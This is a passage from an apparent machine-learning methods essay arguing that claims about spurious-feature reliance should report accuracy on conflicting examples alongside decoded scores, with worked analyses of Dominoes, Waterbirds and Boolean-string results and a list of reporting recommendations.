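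Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset compute its K and trust the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, using the closest benchmark to choose a method for each. On five, the chosen method did at least as well as both the method with the best average over all benchmarks and the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks, but its lead was never much more than a point. On MetaShift, a dataset of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, it did nearly 8 points worse than the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

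## Checking decoded scores against accuracy under distribution shift

Papers often use decoded scores to support claims about reliance, such as the claim that SGD networks rely on a simple feature more than Adam networks do. The argument for also measuring accuracy under distribution shift is that reliance concerns a network's predictions when the features conflict. In Dominoes, trucks usually appear under a 1, and on those images a network gives the same answer whether it follows the digit or the photograph. Its answer on a truck under a 0 shows which of the two it follows.

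Decoding replaces the head that produces those predictions, so decoded scores only set upper limits on the sizes of C and S.

Accuracy on conflicting examples measures the original network's behaviour directly. With two classes, every wrong answer on such an example matches the spurious feature. So anyone who claims that a network relies on a feature, or has stopped relying on it, should report this accuracy, whatever the decoded scores are.

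Any report of accuracy on conflicting examples should also include accuracy on agreeing ones. A network that is right on 60% of the conflicting images and all of the agreeing ones has an S of 0.4. A network that is right on 60% of both kinds is poor at the task overall, and its S is 0.

The check takes little extra work, because the balanced data needed for decoding already include conflicting examples. In the usual procedure, about 1,000 of the 2,000 scoring examples are conflicting, and their embeddings are already stored. Applying the original head takes one weighted sum per example, and the resulting accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. On Waterbirds, fitting the decoder uses half of the 532 balanced images, but the original head was not fitted to any of them, so all 266 conflicting images can be used to measure its accuracy. The standard error is then at most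 3.1 points.

Qiu and colleagues already plot the output and decoded correlations of the same networks side by side. When a dataset lacks one of the groups, as with the chest X-rays that Izmailov and colleagues used, decoding has no advantage because the decoder's data can't be balanced either.

### Three accuracies for the same networks

Vasudeva and colleagues published this kind of comparison for Dominoes. They trained five residual networks per setting from random weights and measured each network's worst-group accuracy on balanced test groups. They tested the original head on normal images and on images with the digit replaced by a black area ("core-only" accuracy), and they tested a refitted head on normal images.

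| | Original | Core-only | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, λ = 0.95, SGD | 0.81% ± 0.38 | 1.66% ± 1.79 | 71.04% ± 0.63 |
| 18 layers, λ = 0.95, Adam | 14.17% ± 3.15 | 20.63% ± 5.75 | 84.66% ± 0.18 |
| 34 layers, λ = 0.95, SGD | 0.24% ± 0.22 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 59.25% ± 3.94 |
| 34 layers, λ = 0.95, Adam | 9.60% ± 4.19 | 18.31% ± 5.32 | 82.68% ± 1.00 |
| 18 layers, λ = 0.99, SGD | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 60.42% ± 7.06 |
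| 18 layers, λ = 0.99, Adam | 0.20% ± 0.28 | 0.41% ± 0.55 | 71.37% ± 1.67 |
| 34 layers, λ = 0.99, SGD | 0.16% ± 0.09 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 47.60% ± 8.55 |
| 34 layers, λ = 0.99, Adam | 0.08% ± 0.11 | 3.32% ± 2.97 | 69.11% ± 3.26 |

Original accuracy is the network's accuracy, without retraining, on images where the digit points to the wrong label. Decoded accuracy is what the network could reach if someone first collected balanced data and fitted a new head. Core-only accuracy is meant to measure how well the trained network classifies the photograph when there is no digit.

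When used as trained, the 18-layer Adam networks at λ = 0.95 classify only 14.17% of the worst group correctly, although they would seem fairly robust from their decoded accuracy of 84.66% alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so the networks are following the digit, on about 86% of the images in that group. The SGD networks do so on about 99%. Adam is better here by every measure, but neither optimiser produced a network that would be safe to use on conflicting images without changing its head.

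Decoded scores also don't reliably show how large Adam's lead is with the original heads. At λ = 0.95, going from 18 to 34 layers widens the decoded lead from 13.6 to 23.4 points but narrows the lead with the original heads from 13.4 to 9.4. At λ = 0.99, Adam's decoded leads are 11.0 points with 18 layers and 21.5 with 34, while no group of networks exceeds 0.2% with its original heads. Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's metrics as significantly better at both agreement rates, but for original accuracy that holds only at 0.95. At 0.99 with 34 layers, SGD leads by a negligible 0.08 points.

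Even the decoded scores at λ = 0.99 may reflect little that the SGD networks learned about vehicles. In a control experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network trained only on digits reached 61.4% on cars and trucks with a new head. The SGD networks scored no higher than this, at 60.42% and 47.60%, while the Adam networks scored 8 to 10 points above it. The control network had 20 layers and different training settings, so the comparison is rough.

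A refitted head also learns from conflicting images that the original network never saw. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training data as a balanced set. For the roughly 10,000 training photographs of cars and trucks, that set held about 2,000 images, of which about 1,000 were conflicting. At λ = 0.99, the 8,000 images left for training included only about 80 conflicting ones. Part of the gap between original and decoded accuracy in such an experiment therefore comes from the new head's much better training data.

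### Reading the core-only column

Core-only accuracy is hard to interpret. Once the digit is blacked out, the groups differ only in the vehicle. A network that predicts the same class for every image is right on all of one group and none of the other, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though its average is 50%. SGD's near-zero scores suggest that its networks did almost exactly this. The network also still receives the black area as input, and Kirichenko and colleagues had warned that a network might treat it as a 1.

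An accuracy of 0% doesn't show that the photograph had no influence. On Waterbirds, the same researchers found that a network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. If this also holds for Dominoes, the black area adds the same amount to every image's score. If that amount favors "truck" strongly enough, the network answers "truck" for every image, however well the rest of the score separates cars from trucks.

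Comparing the order of the scores instead of their signs removes this constant. The measure is the percentage of pairs of one car and one truck, both with a black top half, in which the truck has the higher score. This percentage, known as the area under the ROC curve, is 50% if the photograph has no influence and 100% if the original network ranks every truck above every car. It uses the original head and needs no new fit. It also works on normal images if one compares only cars and trucks under the same digit.

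### The missing number in the Boolean table

Vasudeva and colleagues report test accuracy, DCC and DSC for their Boolean strings, but not accuracy on the strings where the features conflict. A reader who knows how often the features agree in the test strings can still calculate a range for that accuracy from the published numbers.

The paper says that the 10,000 training strings and 5,000 test strings were drawn from the same distribution, but it doesn't give the agreement rate of the test strings. The comparison of SGD and Adam showed that the test strings were almost certainly not balanced. If they had been, SGD's original heads would have beaten the fitted decoders by a wide margin.

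The same reasoning gives a minimum for the agreement rate. If C can't exceed DCC, then a network does best on test strings with rate λ′ when it is right on every agreeing string and on a share DCC of the conflicting ones. Therefore

accuracy ≤ λ′ + (1 − λ′) · DCC, or λ′ ≥ (accuracy − DCC) / (1 − DCC).

With a core staircase of degree 9, SGD reached an accuracy of 83.47% and a DCC of 0.23, which is possible only if λ′ is at least 0.79. Adam's final accuracy of 99.22% and DCC of 0.95 under the main initialization scheme require λ′ to be at least 0.84. The training rate of 0.9 satisfies both bounds, so the test strings probably had the same mix as the training strings. Checking the code that generated the test strings would show whether they did.

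Let A be the test accuracy, and let a and b again be the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting strings. At λ′ = 0.9,

A = 0.9a + 0.1b.

Three facts now limit b:

- a is at most 1, so b ≥ (A − 0.9) / 0.1.
- a − b is S, which is at most DSC, so b ≥ A − 0.9 · DSC.
- a + b − 1 is C, which is at most DCC, so b ≤ (0.9(1 + DCC) − A) / 0.8.

Two of these limits for the main scheme have already come up: SGD's accuracy on conflicting strings was at most about 58%, and Adam's was at least 79%. The DSC now adds a minimum for SGD of 0.8958 − 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.19, and the DCC adds a maximum for Adam of (0.9 × 1.87 − 0.9787) / 0.8 = 0.88. Every step is linear, which means that the limits apply to averages over five networks as well as to single ones. The same calculation works for the other settings at matched training loss:

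| Setting | SGD, conflicting strings | Adam, conflicting strings |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 8, normal, α = 0.01 | 50% to 78% | 81% to 90% |
| Degree 8, normal, α = 0.1 | 61% to 81% | 78% to 88% |
| Degree 8, uniform | 56% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Degree 8, normal, α = 1 (main scheme) | 19% to 58% | 79% to 88% |
| Degree 9, uniform | 17% to 34% | 48% to 73% |

The ranges are clearly separate under the main scheme and at degree 9. They overlap in two of the other settings, and they are only 3 points apart with α = 0.01. So the published numbers support the claim that Adam's networks rely less on the spurious feature for some of these settings, but are inconclusive for others.

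The upper limits rely on the fitted decoder being close to the best possible one. If the best DCC were 0.05 higher than the fitted one, each upper limit would rise by nearly 6 points. The ranges for α = 0.01 would then overlap, but those for the main scheme would still be about 15 points apart. Adam's minimum of 79% depends only on the test accuracy and the agreement rate, not on either decoder.

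SGD's minimum of 19% depends on the DSC, which the paper says was measured on the test set, whereas the DCC was measured on uniformly random strings. If the spurious decoder had been both fitted and scored on strings with the training mix, Adam's DSC could hardly have been as low as 0.36. The Adam networks' predictions match the label on 97.9% of the test strings, and the label matches the spurious feature on 90%, so the predictions must match the spurious feature on at least 87.9%. That is a correlation of at least 0.76, and a good decoder would do at least as well. The researchers most likely fitted the decoder to balanced strings, in which case its score should be about the same on either mix and the 19% minimum holds approximately.

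The existing test data would have made this inference unnecessary. At λ′ = 0.9, about 500 of the 5,000 test strings have conflicting features, enough to measure each network's accuracy on them with a standard error of about 2 points.

### Objections to accuracy under shift

Accuracy under shift can be too low to distinguish between networks. At λ = 0.99 on Dominoes, the original heads all score close to zero, and only the decoded scores show that Adam's embeddings are better. This is a good reason to report decoded scores, but the near-zero accuracies are also worth reporting, because they show that changing the optimiser doesn't help anyone who keeps the original head.

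To find smaller differences in reliance, researchers could make the test less severe. They could train at a lower agreement rate, fade the digit in the test images until the predictions follow the photograph instead, or use the ranking of cars and trucks that share the same digit.

The floor may also depend on the training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues trained with SGD too, and they took their networks' performance on normal images at 99% and 95% agreement as a sign that the networks had learned the core features well. Their conclusion covered three versions of Dominoes together, of which cars and trucks are the hardest, so their results may not contradict the later ones. But they also used an initial learning rate ten times as high (0.01 instead of 0.001) and a weight decay a hundred times as strong (10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵). Repeating the later SGD runs with those settings would show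 how much of the floor is due to the optimiser.

A second objection is that the answer depends on the chosen shift. This is less of a problem if only the agreement rate changes, since accuracies at two rates determine the accuracy at all others. It is a serious problem for other shifts, because a network can do well when a feature is removed but badly when it is reversed. The Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any conflicting images had a worst-group accuracy of 94% on plain grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% on normal test images, some of which have conflicting backgrounds.

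This objection also applies to decoded scores, because they too are computed on particular images. A DCC computed on daytime photographs may not hold for photographs taken at night. Anyone who claims that a network is robust has to specify the shift, whichever measure they use.

Accuracy with the original head understates what the embedding could support. For someone who plans to fit a new head on balanced data, the relevant network is the refitted one, and its worst-group accuracy directly measures accuracy under shift. Decoding is then the right test, provided the decoder is the head they will use. The average correlations are less suitable, since a decoder with a good DCC can still fail badly on one group.

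Finally, a test on conflicting examples is less informative if researchers also used those examples to choose the network. Vasudeva and colleagues chose their benchmark networks by worst-group accuracy on validation data and reported results on separate test data, which avoids this problem. But choosing networks this way requires group labels and conflicting examples, so the results show what each optimiser can do when these are available.

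### Swapping, reversing and erasing features

Dominoes and Boolean strings allow a more informative test than a comparison of groups, because one can change the spurious feature and leave everything else as it was. Show the network each photograph twice, once under a 0 and once under a 1, and sort the photographs by the pair of answers. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 photographs:

| Answers under the two digits | Photographs |
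|---|---|
| Right both times | 550 |
| Wrong both times | 50 |
| Right only when the digit agrees | 380 |
| Right only when the digit conflicts | 20 |

C is the share in the first row minus the share in the second, which is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. S is the share in the third row minus the share in the fourth, which is 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. The pairs also reveal changes that cancel out in S. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs fell into each of the last two rows, S would be 0, yet changing the digit would change the answer for 400 photographs.

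A simpler version of this is to reverse the association for the whole test set. Vasudeva and colleagues did so with the coloured patches on their digits, after training both networks to a loss of 0.005. A network that followed only the patch would score 0% once the colours were swapped. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, which is far above 0% but about what a network would score by always giving the more common answer. Separate accuracies for the two labels would show whether the network was using the digits, and the accuracy before the swap would give S.

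With more than two classes, a wrong answer doesn't have to match the spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues scored the answers on their conflicting images once against the digit and once against the pixel. The two accuracies can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the share of answers that match neither.

They also propose a simple model of how two learned features determine answers. Once both features are strong, each determines a share of the answers equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 would give shares of 75% and 25%. The measured accuracies rose and fell during training much as the model predicts, though the researchers could not measure the strengths.

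People can write text examples in which two features conflict, even when the features don't occupy separate parts of the text. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell Spanish code from English prose. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code then show whether it relies on the language or the kind of text. Reporting those two groups separately is useful because the classifier might rely on the language in one and the kind of text in the other. One should also train a second classifier on the opposite pairing, English code and Spanish prose, in case the result depends on which language was paired with which kind of text.

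When changing the input is impractical, one can instead remove the feature from the embedding and keep the original head. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with a language model. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the classifier's direction from the representation. They repeated this until no linear classifier could recover the property, then measured how much the model's predictions had changed. The classifier's initial accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property changed the predictions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a property in one step while changing the representation as little as possible.

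This test can distinguish networks A and B, which share an embedding of f_c and f_s but use different heads. Erasing f_s does not change A's predictions. B uses only f_s, so after the erasure it makes the same prediction for every example, and its S falls from 1 to 0.

Erasing a feature is safer with balanced data. At λ = 0.9, the core feature predicts the spurious one 90% of the time, so the repeated procedure would go on to remove the core feature as well. It also helps to remove the same number of random directions from another copy of the embedding, as Elazar and colleagues did, because any large change to the embedding may disturb the predictions.

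### What to report

A paper that uses decoded scores to compare training methods could include the following without much extra work:

1. The agreement rate and the number of examples per group in the training data, in the data for fitting and scoring the decoders, and in the test data.
2. The original head's accuracy on every group, with C and S computed from balanced examples.
3. The decoded scores of the same networks at the same point in training, computed on the same examples, along with the scores of an untrained network.
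4. At least one test in which the spurious feature is reversed or swapped, on examples that played no part in choosing the network.
5. The results of each seed, and the rule used to choose the learning rate and other settings.
6. Wording that matches the evidence: "encodes" for a result from a new decoder, and "relies on" only for a result from the original head.
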